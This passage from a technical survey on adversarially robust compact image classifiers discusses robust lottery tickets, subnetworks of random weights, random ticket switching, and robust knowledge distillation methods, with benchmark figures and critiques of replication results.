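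This is surprising, since removing half of the remaining weights should lower accuracy. In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, the same step lowered the accuracy of Flying Bird's best ResNet-18 checkpoint by more than a point but raised the final checkpoint's accuracy from 48.10% to 48.46%. The benchmark's networks may therefore have come from late in training, when extra sparsity still limits the damage from overfitting. This can't fully explain why Flying Bird's ResNet-18 rose from 39.81% to 47.43% on SVHN, a jump so large that the 90% run probably went wrong.

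A cleaner test would train the same network at several sparsities from several random starts, and run AutoAttack on both the final checkpoint and the one chosen using held-out images.

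## Robust subnetworks: lottery tickets and masks on untrained weights

Robust Bird returns the weights it keeps to their random starting values and trains them from there. The idea comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. According to this hypothesis, a large random network contains sparse subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone from their starting values.

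Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, made the stronger conjecture that a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network of the same size. Obtaining this subnetwork requires finding the right mask but not training the weights.

Both ideas have robust versions, and researchers have also looked for robust subnetworks inside networks trained on ordinary images:

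| Robust subnetwork | Weights | How the search finds the mask | Training after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable ticket | Random at first | Adversarial training, then removal of the smallest weights | Full adversarial training |
| Robust scratch ticket | Random and frozen | Scores trained on adversarial images | None |
| HYDRA's hidden subnetwork | Trained on ordinary images, then frozen | Scores trained on adversarial images | None |

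All three need adversarial images at some stage. In a ticket "without training", the weights keep their random values while an optimizer adjusts the mask to lower the adversarial loss.

### Tickets that still need training

Frankle and Carbin found their lottery tickets by pruning in rounds. Each round trains the network, removes the smallest weights and returns the others to their starting values. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, ten rounds leave about 11% of the original weights. With adversarial training, this would require ten computationally intensive runs before the final one.

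According to Piras and colleagues, Cosentino and others (2019) were the first to use adversarial training in the search for lottery tickets. Bai Li and others (2020) pruned in a single round and found almost no difference from pruning repeatedly.

In the 2024 benchmark, tickets from Li's method had no advantage over ordinary pruning. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, they had 41.31% accuracy under AutoAttack at 90% sparsity and 31.37% at 99%. Magnitude pruning with LAMP's per-layer sparsity levels was 0.9 and 5.6 points more accurate. A ticket search also requires training a network before the final training starts, so it saves compute only if the search can stop early, as in Robust Bird.

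### Why a random network can contain a good subnetwork

Ramanujan and colleagues offer a counting argument for very wide networks. Let $q$ be the chance that one particular subnetwork happens to have weights close enough to those of a good trained network, and let $S$ be the number of subnetworks. The chance that none of them is close enough is then roughly

$$(1-q)^S$$

The number $q$ is tiny, but $S$ grows so quickly with width that the result approaches zero. This is an intuition, not a proof, because the formula treats the subnetworks as independent even though they share weights.

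A mask can approximate a trained connection by selecting from random ones. Suppose a trained network has a connection of strength 0.5, and the random network has 100 parallel paths between the same two points, with strengths drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. Each path has a 5% chance of being within 0.05 of the target, so there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is. The mask keeps that path and removes the others. Keeping several paths can give an even closer match, since ten paths have 1,024 subsets, most with a different total strength.

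*Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling* (Gorbett and Whitley, 2023) reviews the proofs that networks with untrained weights contain accurate subnetworks. Malach and others (2020) proved this for networks with enough extra weights. Later proofs reduced the extra width required to a logarithmic factor, and Chijiwa and others (2021) reduced it to a constant factor by letting the search replace some pruned weights with new random ones.

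These results are about imitating a trained network, but they have a consequence for robustness. Suppose the trained network is robust on a picture $x$, so that its true class $y$ leads every other class by at least $m$ at every point within the attacker's budget. If each of the subnetwork's logits $\hat z$ is within $\tau$ of the trained network's at all those points, then for every wrong class $k$

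$$\hat z_y(x+\delta) - \hat z_k(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m - 2\tau$$

With a lead of 0.5 and an error of 0.2, the subnetwork's true class still leads by at least 0.1, so no attack within the budget succeeds. A random network wide enough to imitate a robust one this closely therefore contains a robust subnetwork. However, the imitation has to be close on attacked images as well as clean ones, and the argument doesn't show that gradient descent will find the mask.

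Ramanujan and colleagues searched for subnetworks by training a score for each weight, using an algorithm called edge-popup that HYDRA later adapted. On ImageNet, they kept 30% of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50. The subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and 73.3% clean accuracy, matching a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. On CIFAR-10, the search did best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. They attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights stay. The very sparse tickets useful for compression are therefore harder to find.

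### Robust scratch tickets

Fu and colleagues combined this search with adversarial training. With $\theta_0$ for the random weights and $\hat m$ for the mask, they solve

$$\min_{\hat m}\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta_0 \odot \hat m,\; x_i+\delta,\; y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat m\|_0 \le k$$

The procedure for CIFAR-10 has four steps:

1. Draw random weights, freeze them, and give each one a trainable score.
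2. Build the mask from the highest scores, keeping the same share of weights in every layer.
3. Attack the masked network with seven-step PGD, and use the straight-through estimator to update all the scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for 160 epochs and keep the final mask.

The search trains one number per weight, as adversarial training does, and each update needs the same PGD attack, so it saves little or no training compute. On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues reduced the compute by using one-step FGSM from a random starting point and running the search for 100 epochs.

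The choice of random weights matters. Of four initializations, the best was the signed Kaiming constant, which sets every weight in a layer to $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ at random, with

$$\sigma = \sqrt{2/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs to each neuron. With 576 inputs, every weight is +0.059 or −0.059. Ramanujan and colleagues had already found this initialization much better than normally distributed weights, by 68.6% to 61.71% clean accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

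After masking, each weight is $-\sigma$, 0 or $+\sigma$, so the ticket is also heavily quantized. A random seed can regenerate the signs, which leaves only the mask to store. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, the mask takes about 1.4 megabytes, compared with 45 megabytes for the dense network at 32 bits. A trained network at 90% sparsity with 8-bit weights would need about 2.5 megabytes, including its own mask.

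### How robust the tickets were

The adversarially trained dense ResNet-18 had 81.73% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.19% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. A randomly initialized ResNet-18 masked to keep 20% of its weights scored 2.43 points lower on clean images and 2.08 points lower under PGD. Fu and colleagues also masked a larger random network, a WideResNet-32, to keep 10% of its weights. It beat the dense ResNet-18 by 1.14 points under PGD with 60% fewer weights.

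The size of the random network also mattered on ImageNet. Clean accuracy comes before the slash and PGD accuracy after it:

| Network | Weights | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained dense ResNet-18 | 11.17 million | 56.25 / 37.09 | 50.41 / 25.46 |
| Random ResNet-50, 40% kept | 9.41 million | 53.84 / 35.24 | 46.36 / 21.99 |
| Random ResNet-101, 25% kept | 10.62 million | 60.56 / 40.65 | 54.84 / 26.68 |

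The ResNet-101 ticket beat the trained ResNet-18 by 3.56 points at the smaller budget and 1.22 at the larger one. But ResNet-101 is much deeper, and on a chip that cannot skip zeros, the ticket needs as much computation as the full ResNet-101. It would be fairer to compare the ticket with a sparse ResNet-101 that has trained weights. Fu and colleagues made that kind of comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that subnetworks of adversarially trained networks were consistently more robust than subnetworks with random weights.

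Finding robust tickets also depends on removing weights individually. Masks that removed whole rows or kernels within filters gave less robust tickets, and the search failed to find a reasonably robust ticket when it removed whole channels.

Under AutoAttack, the mask that kept 20% of the weights had 42.55% accuracy, 3.84 points below the dense network's 46.39%. This gap is almost twice as large as under PGD. Masks that kept 5%, 10% and 30% of the weights had accuracies between 45.1% and 45.8%. There is no obvious reason why 20% would be a bad choice, so differences of two or three points between tickets may be mostly noise.

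The published attacks may also have been too weak, against both dense networks and tickets. The dense ResNet-18's accuracy fell by about 35 points when the perturbation budget rose from 0 to 8/255, but by only 5 more when it rose to 12/255. Accuracy that levels off this far above zero suggests a weak attack, unless the figures at 12/255 come from networks trained for that budget.

The same doubt applies to the claim that the tickets resist large $\ell_2$ attacks better than dense networks. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, the ResNet-18 ticket with 10% of its weights had 42.81% accuracy and the dense network 39.04%. That budget allows many perturbations, including all those that change each pixel value by at most 8/255, since their $\ell_2$ norm is at most 1.74. Yet the ticket's accuracy was only 2.5 points lower than under AutoAttack at 8/255, so the $\ell_2$ attack probably missed many adversarial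 examples.

### Whether the starting values matter

Fu and colleagues also trained their tickets' weights adversarially after the search, starting either from the random values used in the search or from new ones. With 1% to 20% of the weights kept, training from the original values mostly gave the best robust accuracy, but never more than about 3.5 points above the untrained ticket's. With 5% to 20% kept, training from new values gave no better robust accuracy than the untrained tickets, and sometimes worse.

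Fu and colleagues conclude that their tickets have a better initialization. This is true, but it isn't a clean test of Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis, because the search chose the mask to suit those exact initial weights. Redrawing the signs at random flips about half of them, so training then starts with a mask chosen for different weights.

The evidence is weaker for trainable tickets, whose masks depend on the sizes of trained weights. Cosentino and others sometimes gave their tickets new random values. Robust Bird's mask, with its original values, was about as robust as a random mask that kept a suitable share of the weights in each layer. Inherited starting values helped Ye and colleagues' small MNIST networks only sometimes.

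The starting values probably matter a lot when the search fits the mask to them, and much less otherwise. This could be tested by training a network with the same mask from its original values and from several new sets, then running AutoAttack on each result. In practice, keeping the original values makes sense because storing the random seed takes almost no space.

### Robust subnetworks inside ordinary networks

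Sehwag and colleagues tried the same kind of search on trained weights. They started with a VGG-16 trained only on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD. They then used HYDRA to remove half of its weights without fine-tuning the rest. The resulting subnetwork had 43.5% accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

They repeated the search with three kinds of pretraining and three goals. One goal was certified accuracy from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. A large enough majority guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation within the budget changes the result. PGD accuracy in this table is at 8/255 and certified accuracy at 2/255:

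| Training of the dense network | Best clean accuracy found | Best PGD accuracy found | Best certified accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 43.5% | 53.0% |
| Adversarial | 94.1% | 51.4% | 63.6% |
| Randomized smoothing | 93.7% | 48.8% | 60.7% |

Each figure belongs to a different subnetwork, so none of them combines 95.0% clean accuracy with 43.5% under attack.

Masked gradients can't produce the certified results, so these results show that an ordinary network contains robust subnetworks, at least at the smaller budget and with the noisy voting. The subnetwork with 63.6% certified accuracy beat the dense network trained for smoothing, which had 61.1%.

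Starting from adversarially trained weights instead of ordinarily trained ones raised PGD accuracy by 8 points. Ordinary training may even give a worse starting point than no training, since Fu and colleagues found that masks on random weights were consistently more robust than masks on ordinarily trained weights. They also found that random noise in the image greatly changed the ordinarily trained network's hidden features, which may explain the result.

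### The failed replication

For the 2024 benchmark, Piras and colleagues ran the published code for scratch tickets and tested the results with AutoAttack at 8/255. Clean accuracy comes before the slash:

| Dataset and network | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 60.92 / 14.31 | 56.93 / 16.76 | 48.90 / 15.16 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 75.81 / 26.99 | 71.45 / 23.94 | 64.16 / 14.80 |
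| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 79.89 / 34.15 | 74.90 / 31.94 | 61.55 / 25.35 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 88.74 / 43.99 | 87.64 / 41.91 | 88.42 / 41.25 |

Fu and colleagues had reported 45.30% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 ticket with 10% of its weights, so the new ticket scored 31 points lower. Piras and colleagues put the shortfall on CIFAR-10 at about 15 points, which doesn't match this comparison. They said they had trouble reproducing the results and would welcome the original checkpoints.

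Clean accuracy fell too, so a stronger attack can't be the main reason for the gap. Fu and colleagues' ResNet-18 tickets averaged 77.49% clean accuracy across six sparsity levels, while the new ticket had 60.92%. The new search must have found a worse subnetwork. The search may be sensitive to its settings, since the initialization makes a large difference and Fu and colleagues used a tenth of their usual learning rate on SVHN. The networks may also differ, because the original ResNet-18 was a variant called PreActResNet-18.

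The results on SVHN are more encouraging. The VGG-16 ticket had 43.99% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity and 41.25% at 99%, while HYDRA, which also trains the weights, had 45.85% and 40.30%. The method can therefore produce robust networks from random weights, but its CIFAR-10 figures are not a reliable reason to choose it. Anyone who tries it on CIFAR-10 can check clean accuracy before running AutoAttack. If a ResNet-18 ticket's clean accuracy is far below 77%, the search needs fixing first.

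### Switching at random between tickets

One random network can contain tickets of several sizes, and adversarial examples made for one of them often fail on another. Fu and colleagues turned this into a defence that picks one of six tickets at random for each prediction. The tickets keep between 5% and 30% of the weights. A later section covers networks that switch at random between bit widths, which rely on the same mismatch. Fu and colleagues tested the ResNet-18 version on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

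| Attack | Switching between tickets | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on one ticket chosen at random | 63.93% | 50.19% (ordinary PGD) |
| PGD on the average prediction of all six | 59.05% | – |
| PGD with gradients averaged over all six | 57.59% | – |
| Carlini-Wagner, limited to 8/255 | 54.02% | 48.99% |
| AutoAttack | 51.92% | 46.39% |

The highest figure is for an attacker who guesses which ticket the network will use, and with six tickets the guess is right one time in six. If a single ticket has about 48% accuracy under a direct attack, the accuracy after a wrong guess must be about 67%. But an attacker who knows the six tickets doesn't have to guess, because six are few enough to attack together.

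Fu and colleagues built two adaptive attacks that do this, one of them by expectation over transformation. AutoAttack was stronger than both, lowering accuracy by almost 6 points more. Neither adaptive attack always beat the other. On the WideResNet-32, attacking the average prediction worked better than averaging the gradients.

AutoAttack at its default settings doesn't average over a network's random choices, so a version adapted to all six tickets might lower accuracy further. There is a limit to how far it can fall, however. Let $c_j$ be 1 if ticket $j$ classifies the attacked picture correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

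$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} c_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\; \min_{\delta}\; c_j(x+\delta)$$

The attacker needs a single perturbation for all six tickets on the left but may use a different one for each ticket on the right. Switching is therefore at least as robust as the tickets are on average.

Fu and colleagues published AutoAttack results for four of the six tickets, which average 44.7%. If that is close to the tickets' true robustness, switching between them gives a robust accuracy between about 45% and 52%. The dense network has 46.39%, so switching could add between zero and about 5 points, while clean accuracy falls by 4.2 points.

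Switching also gives a persistent attacker more chances. If an altered picture fools two of the six tickets, a single attempt succeeds a third of the time, but at least one of five attempts succeeds 87% of the time. A system that lets users submit the same picture repeatedly would lose much of the benefit of switching.

The defence also works on adversarially trained weights, where switching between masks gave 0.84 points more accuracy under PGD and 1.58 more on clean images than it did on random weights. The advantage of random weights is that several tasks can share them, each with its own mask that adds only about 3% of the size of a 32-bit network. For CIFAR-100, a mask that kept 5% of random weights was 1.68 points more robust than one on weights adversarially trained for CIFAR-10. Scratch tickets may be most useful on devices that have to run many robust classifiers with little storage,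 if their accuracy can be reproduced.

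## Distilling a robust teacher into a small student

A distilled student is a small dense network, so it runs fast without special hardware. But if it is trained to match a robust teacher only on clean images, it may gain very little of the teacher's robustness.

### When clean images are enough

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, distilled several teachers into MobileNetV2, which has about 2.3 million weights. They used clean CIFAR-10 images and no true labels. Clean accuracy comes before the slash and accuracy under 20-step PGD after it:

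| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75 / 0.0 | 93.53 / 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 76.54 / 44.46 | 76.86 / 38.21 |
| WRN-34-10, PGD training | 84.41 / 45.75 | 92.49 / 5.46 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 84.92 / 56.61 | 85.6 / 21.69 |

The robust ResNet-18 teacher passed most of its robustness to its student, but the two wide teachers did not. On CIFAR-100, a wide teacher with 28.36% PGD accuracy produced a student with 1.30%.

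The third row suggests why. That student was 8 points more accurate on clean images than its teacher, so it had learned roughly what ordinary training would have taught it. A wide network can fit its adversarial training images so closely that its outputs on them nearly match the true labels, and training a student to copy those outputs is then almost the same as ordinary training.

Adding true labels to the loss had a similar effect. With the robust ResNet-18 as teacher, giving the true labels 1% of the weight lowered the student's PGD accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%, and giving them 5% lowered it to 9.65%.

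Random crops and flips raised the student's PGD accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%, because they gave the student more images on which to match the teacher. Distillation temperatures from 10 to 100 worked about equally well.

Distillation on clean images is therefore worth trying when the teacher's outputs on the training images are far from certain and the loss leaves out the true labels. It took 5.1 hours, while adversarially training the same student took 41 hours. But adversarial training without a teacher gave 46.90% PGD accuracy, well above that of any of these distilled students.

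### Four losses and their attacks

Goldblum and colleagues' remedy, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), attacks the student during training and teaches it to give the same output on the attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one.

Later methods change the attack, the target or both. RSLAD, from *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), replaces the true label everywhere with the robust teacher's probabilities, known as soft labels. Introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), from *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021), relies less on the teacher where the teacher does badly. AdaAD, from *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), uses both the teacher and the student to construct the attack.

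In the table, $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ is the attacked image and $y$ is the true label. $S$ and $T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The formulas omit the temperature.

| Method | The attack chooses $x'$ to raise | Training lowers |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'),y)$ | $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),T(x))+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x),y)$ |
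| RSLAD | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),T(x))$ | $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),T(x))+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x),T(x))$ |
| IAD | $\mathrm{CE}(S(x'),y)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),T(x))+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),S(x))$ |
| AdaAD | $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),T(x'))$ | $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),T(x'))+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x),T(x))$ |

In ARD and RSLAD, only the student receives the attacked image. IAD also passes it through the teacher, but only to set the weight

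$$\gamma = 1 - T_y(x')^{\beta}$$

where $T_y(x')$ is the teacher's probability for the true class. Zhu and colleagues observed that teachers misclassify more and more of the student's adversarial images as training goes on. When that happens, $\gamma$ rises, and the student's own output on the clean image becomes a second target.

The correction is mild. With their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 0.01 if the teacher gives the true class 90% and still only 0.37 if it gives 1%. The teacher's term keeps its full weight either way. The target in that term also comes from the clean image, so a mistake on the attacked image doesn't corrupt it. (A second version of IAD does use the teacher's output on the attacked image, and Zi and colleagues list yet another formula, so it is worth checking which one a published result used.)

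AdaAD gives the attacked image to both networks. The attack uses gradients through both to search for the point where their outputs differ most. Zi and colleagues had already tried the same pair of losses and got 49.83% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.49% for RSLAD. They don't say whether their gradients passed through the teacher. If the gradients didn't, that may explain the poor result. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) found that AdaAD loses a lot of robustness if the attack uses the student alone.

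AdaAD takes much more computation than ARD and RSLAD because it runs the teacher forward and backward at every attack step, while they need only one forward pass of the teacher per training image. A WRN-34-10 teacher needs about 70 times as many operations per image as a MobileNetV2 student.

Goldblum and colleagues also made a fast version of ARD that uses each backward pass to update both the attack and the weights. MobileNetV2 trained this way in about 5 hours and reached 37.07% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 23.13% when trained the same way without a teacher.

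### A hard label and a soft label

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and an attacked picture shows a cat. A hard label assigns all the probability to the true class, while a robust teacher might give 70% to cat and 25% to dog. At a temperature of 1, gradient descent moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
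|---|---|---|---|
| Student's output on the attacked image | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in logits with the hard label | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Soft label | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Change in logits with the soft label | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |

Training on the hard label keeps raising the cat logit even when the student already classifies the image correctly. Giving cat a 99% probability, with the rest split evenly, requires a gap of 5.3 between the cat and dog logits, while matching the soft label requires a gap of only 1.03. In ARD and RSLAD, the student has to maintain the gap for every perturbation within the budget, which should be easier for a small network when the gap is smaller.

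Soft labels work best when they come from a robust teacher. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with RSLAD's loss and three kinds of soft label. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.87% with labels from an ordinarily trained teacher, 47.88% with hard labels smoothed by a fixed formula, and 51.49% with labels from a robust teacher.

### Results against training without a teacher

Zi and colleagues used a TRADES WRN-34-10 as teacher, with 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues reran the earlier methods alongside AdaAD with two teachers, and the figures here are for the stronger one, a WRN-34-20 with 57.71%. All are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with clean accuracy before the slash and AutoAttack accuracy after it:

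| Training | ResNet-18, Zi | MobileNetV2, Zi | ResNet-18, Huang | MobileNetV2, Huang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no teacher | 83.38 / 45.83 | 82.48 / 46.32 | 82.95 / 47.69 | 77.54 / 44.56 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 81.93 / 49.23 | 80.57 / 47.17 | 83.00 / 49.21 | 79.80 / 45.67 |
| ARD | 83.93 / 49.19 | 83.20 / 48.34 | 84.03 / 48.07 | 79.56 / 44.04 |
| IAD | 83.24 / 49.10 | 81.91 / 48.40 | 84.71 / 49.85 | 83.31 / 47.11 |
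| RSLAD | 83.38 / 51.49 | 83.40 / 50.17 | 83.52 / 48.66 | 81.11 / 46.75 |
| AdaAD | – | – | 85.58 / 51.37 | 83.79 / 47.66 |
| AdaAD with IAD | – | – | 85.04 / 52.96 | 84.63 / 49.29 |

Distillation looks better when compared with plain PGD training than with TRADES, which also needs no teacher. On ResNet-18, ARD was no more robust than TRADES in either set of experiments.

RSLAD beat TRADES by 2.3 points on ResNet-18 in the original comparison but trailed it by 0.6 when Huang and colleagues reran it. They trained for 200 epochs instead of 300, used a different teacher, and dropped RSLAD's clean-image term, so the method may be sensitive to its settings. Longer training doesn't explain the original lead, because TRADES reached only 49.50% when Zi and colleagues ran it for 300 epochs.

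Zi and colleagues got about two-thirds of RSLAD's improvement over TRADES without a large teacher. When they used a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES to teach another ResNet-18, the student reached 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with its teacher's 49.23%. Using the much larger WRN-34-10 as the teacher raised the student's accuracy to 51.49%.

AdaAD also works with a larger perturbation budget during training. When Huang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255 but still tested at 8/255, the ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 51.37% to 54.23%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. With the weaker teacher, whose AutoAttack accuracy was 51.79%, the student reached 52.86%. The other methods fell below 40%.

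The fixed targets in ARD and RSLAD probably explain the difference. A perturbation of 32/255 can make a cat look quite unlike a cat, yet both methods still train the student to give the output that suits the clean image. AdaAD trains the student to match the teacher's output on the perturbed image, so the target changes with the image.

MobileNetV2 has about as many weights as a ResNet-18 pruned to 80% sparsity. HARP's ResNet-18 had 48.86% accuracy under AutoAttack at that sparsity, while the best distilled MobileNetV2 had 50.17%. Pruning and distillation therefore give similar robustness at this size, but the training recipes differ, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation is better.

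### Why a stronger teacher may not help

Zi and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 student with six teachers:

| Teacher | Teacher under AutoAttack | Student under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 50.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 50.46% | 50.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47% | 50.80% |
| WRN-34-10 | 53.08% | 51.49% |
| WRN-34-20 | 56.86% | 50.49% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.20% | 50.27% |

They called this pattern robust saturation and suggested that the largest teachers are too complex for the student to learn from. The peak at WRN-34-10 may be noise, since the students differ by only 1.2 points and each figure seems to come from one run. The evidence is clearer that a teacher with 8 more points of robustness did not produce a more robust student.

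Size doesn't fully explain this. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) sorted many teachers by architecture and found no consistent trend. A better predictor was how often the student's adversarial examples also fool the teacher, and the paper's method weights the training images accordingly. IAD, by contrast, treats a teacher fooled by such examples as less reliable.

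Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to particular training images. They trained 60 networks of each architecture using six methods, four of which involved a teacher, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified under attack at their most robust checkpoints. The count, out of 50,000 images, was 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. A small network therefore cannot robustly learn many of the images that a wide one can.

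A confident teacher does harm on exactly these images. In Lee and Chung's two-class model, the teacher gives the true class probability $\sigma(t)$ and the student gives it $\sigma(f)$ on the attacked image, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's output $f$ works out to

$$\sigma(f) - \sigma(t)$$

A student that cannot detect the relevant feature starts with $f$ near 0, or a probability of 0.5. If the teacher's probability is also 0.5, the gradient is zero and the student does not change. If the teacher is nearly certain, the gradient stays at about −0.5 until the student fits the image some other way. It can do so only by memorizing the image's random noise, which an attacker can then exploit on new images.

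Lee and Chung prove that in this model, the student's robust test error goes to zero with the uncertain teacher but stays at about one half or more with the confident one. Their proof assumes that the two-layer student cannot detect one feature at all and that the uncertain teacher cannot detect it either, but whether a real network can detect a feature is less clear-cut.

The experiments support the mechanism, though. Lee and Chung measured each teacher's entropy, which is zero when it is certain and 2.30 when it considers all ten classes equally likely. On the hard images, one teacher averaged 0.059, or about 99% confidence in a single class, and another averaged 1.882. They distilled each with five methods and ran AutoAttack at the end of training:

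| Method | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |

IGDM, the gradient-matching method from 2023, also trains the student to respond to changes in the image as the teacher does. The average gap between the two teachers is 9.9 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst methods with the uncertain teacher.

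The comparison does not include a student trained without a teacher. But Zi and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored 43.64% at the end of plain PGD training, so the confident teacher probably made most of these students worse than they would have been without a teacher.

Early stopping would have helped, because the students' robust accuracy fell late in training, by an average of 7.2 points with the confident teacher and 0.5 points with the uncertain one. If these drops are in PGD accuracy, about 6 points of the 12.5-point PGD gap between the two teachers' students already existed at the students' best checkpoints.

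Huang and colleagues claim that AdaAD, unlike ARD and RSLAD, benefits from a more robust teacher. But their stronger teacher appears to be the same WRN-34-20 that Lee and Chung classify as uncertain, so the teacher's uncertainty may have helped as much as its robustness.

Before choosing a teacher, an engineer can apply Lee and Chung's test:

1. Train one small network with PGD and keep its most robust checkpoint.
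2. Collect the training images that this checkpoint misclassifies under attack.
3. Attack each candidate teacher on those images with ten-step PGD and average its entropy.
4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Candidate teachers have to be robust on the easier images, since a useless network that is uncertain about everything would otherwise pass. An earlier checkpoint of the same teacher may also work better. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) found that the student's robustness peaked when the teacher stopped training at an intermediate point.

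### Newer methods and generated images

Recent methods mostly change the images on which the student copies the teacher. *DARD* (2025) trains the teacher on adversarial examples made for the student, then trains the student on the teacher's soft labels for both clean and attacked images. This addresses the weakness IAD was meant to handle, but requires retraining the large teacher.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, add a second altered image, $x_c$, within the same budget. They require that

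$$\mathrm{CE}(T(x_c), y) \le \mathrm{CE}(T(x), y)$$

so the teacher does at least as well on this image as on the clean one. They report consistent gains over earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies distillation to certified accuracy.

Extra training images may help a small network more than any of these losses. The PreActResNet-18 trained on generated images without a teacher scored more than 4 points higher under AutoAttack than Huang and colleagues' best student. The two approaches can be combined, because a teacher can supply soft labels for images that have no true label.

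However, a teacher trained on generated images isn't necessarily a good one. Lee and Chung's confident teacher, a WRN-70-16 trained on 100 million generated images, was far more robust than their uncertain teacher, but its students did much worse than the uncertain teacher's students.

### Distillation as a repair after pruning

A pruned network can be the student of its own dense version. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (2022) uses this setup to avoid the PGD attacks that make fine-tuning slow. Its method, PwoA, starts from a robust dense network and trains the pruned one to match the dense one's outputs on clean images. A second loss term, based on a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC, discourages hidden features from carrying image details unrelated to the label.

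Pruning without adversarial examples needs some such protection. A simple version that removed half the weights of a WRN-34-10 for CIFAR-100 left it with no robustness to AutoAttack.

Piras and colleagues tested the repair in their 2024 benchmark. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PwoA reached 45.35% accuracy under AutoAttack at 90% sparsity, level with HARP and 2 points above HYDRA, both of which fine-tune on attacked images. At 99% sparsity its accuracy was 28.95%, below the 30.04% from the simplest magnitude pruning with adversarial fine-tuning.

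The difference probably depends on how much of the dense network's behaviour remains after pruning. At 90% sparsity, the pruned network may still respond to attacked images much as the dense network does, so matching the dense network on clean images restores most of what was lost. At 99%, the pruned network has to relearn its responses, and matching on clean images doesn't constrain how it responds to attacked versions of them.

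For pruning that severe, it makes more sense to fine-tune with the ARD or RSLAD loss, using the dense network as the teacher. Judging by Goldblum and colleagues' timings, this would take about eight times as long as distillation on clean images.

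## Quantizing a robust network

Quantizing an adversarially trained network to 8 bits barely reduces its robustness. At 3 bits, published results range from a moderate loss of robustness to a complete collapse. Researchers disagree about whether using fewer bits makes a network more or less robust, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they trained their networks and which numbers they quantized.

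### Error amplification

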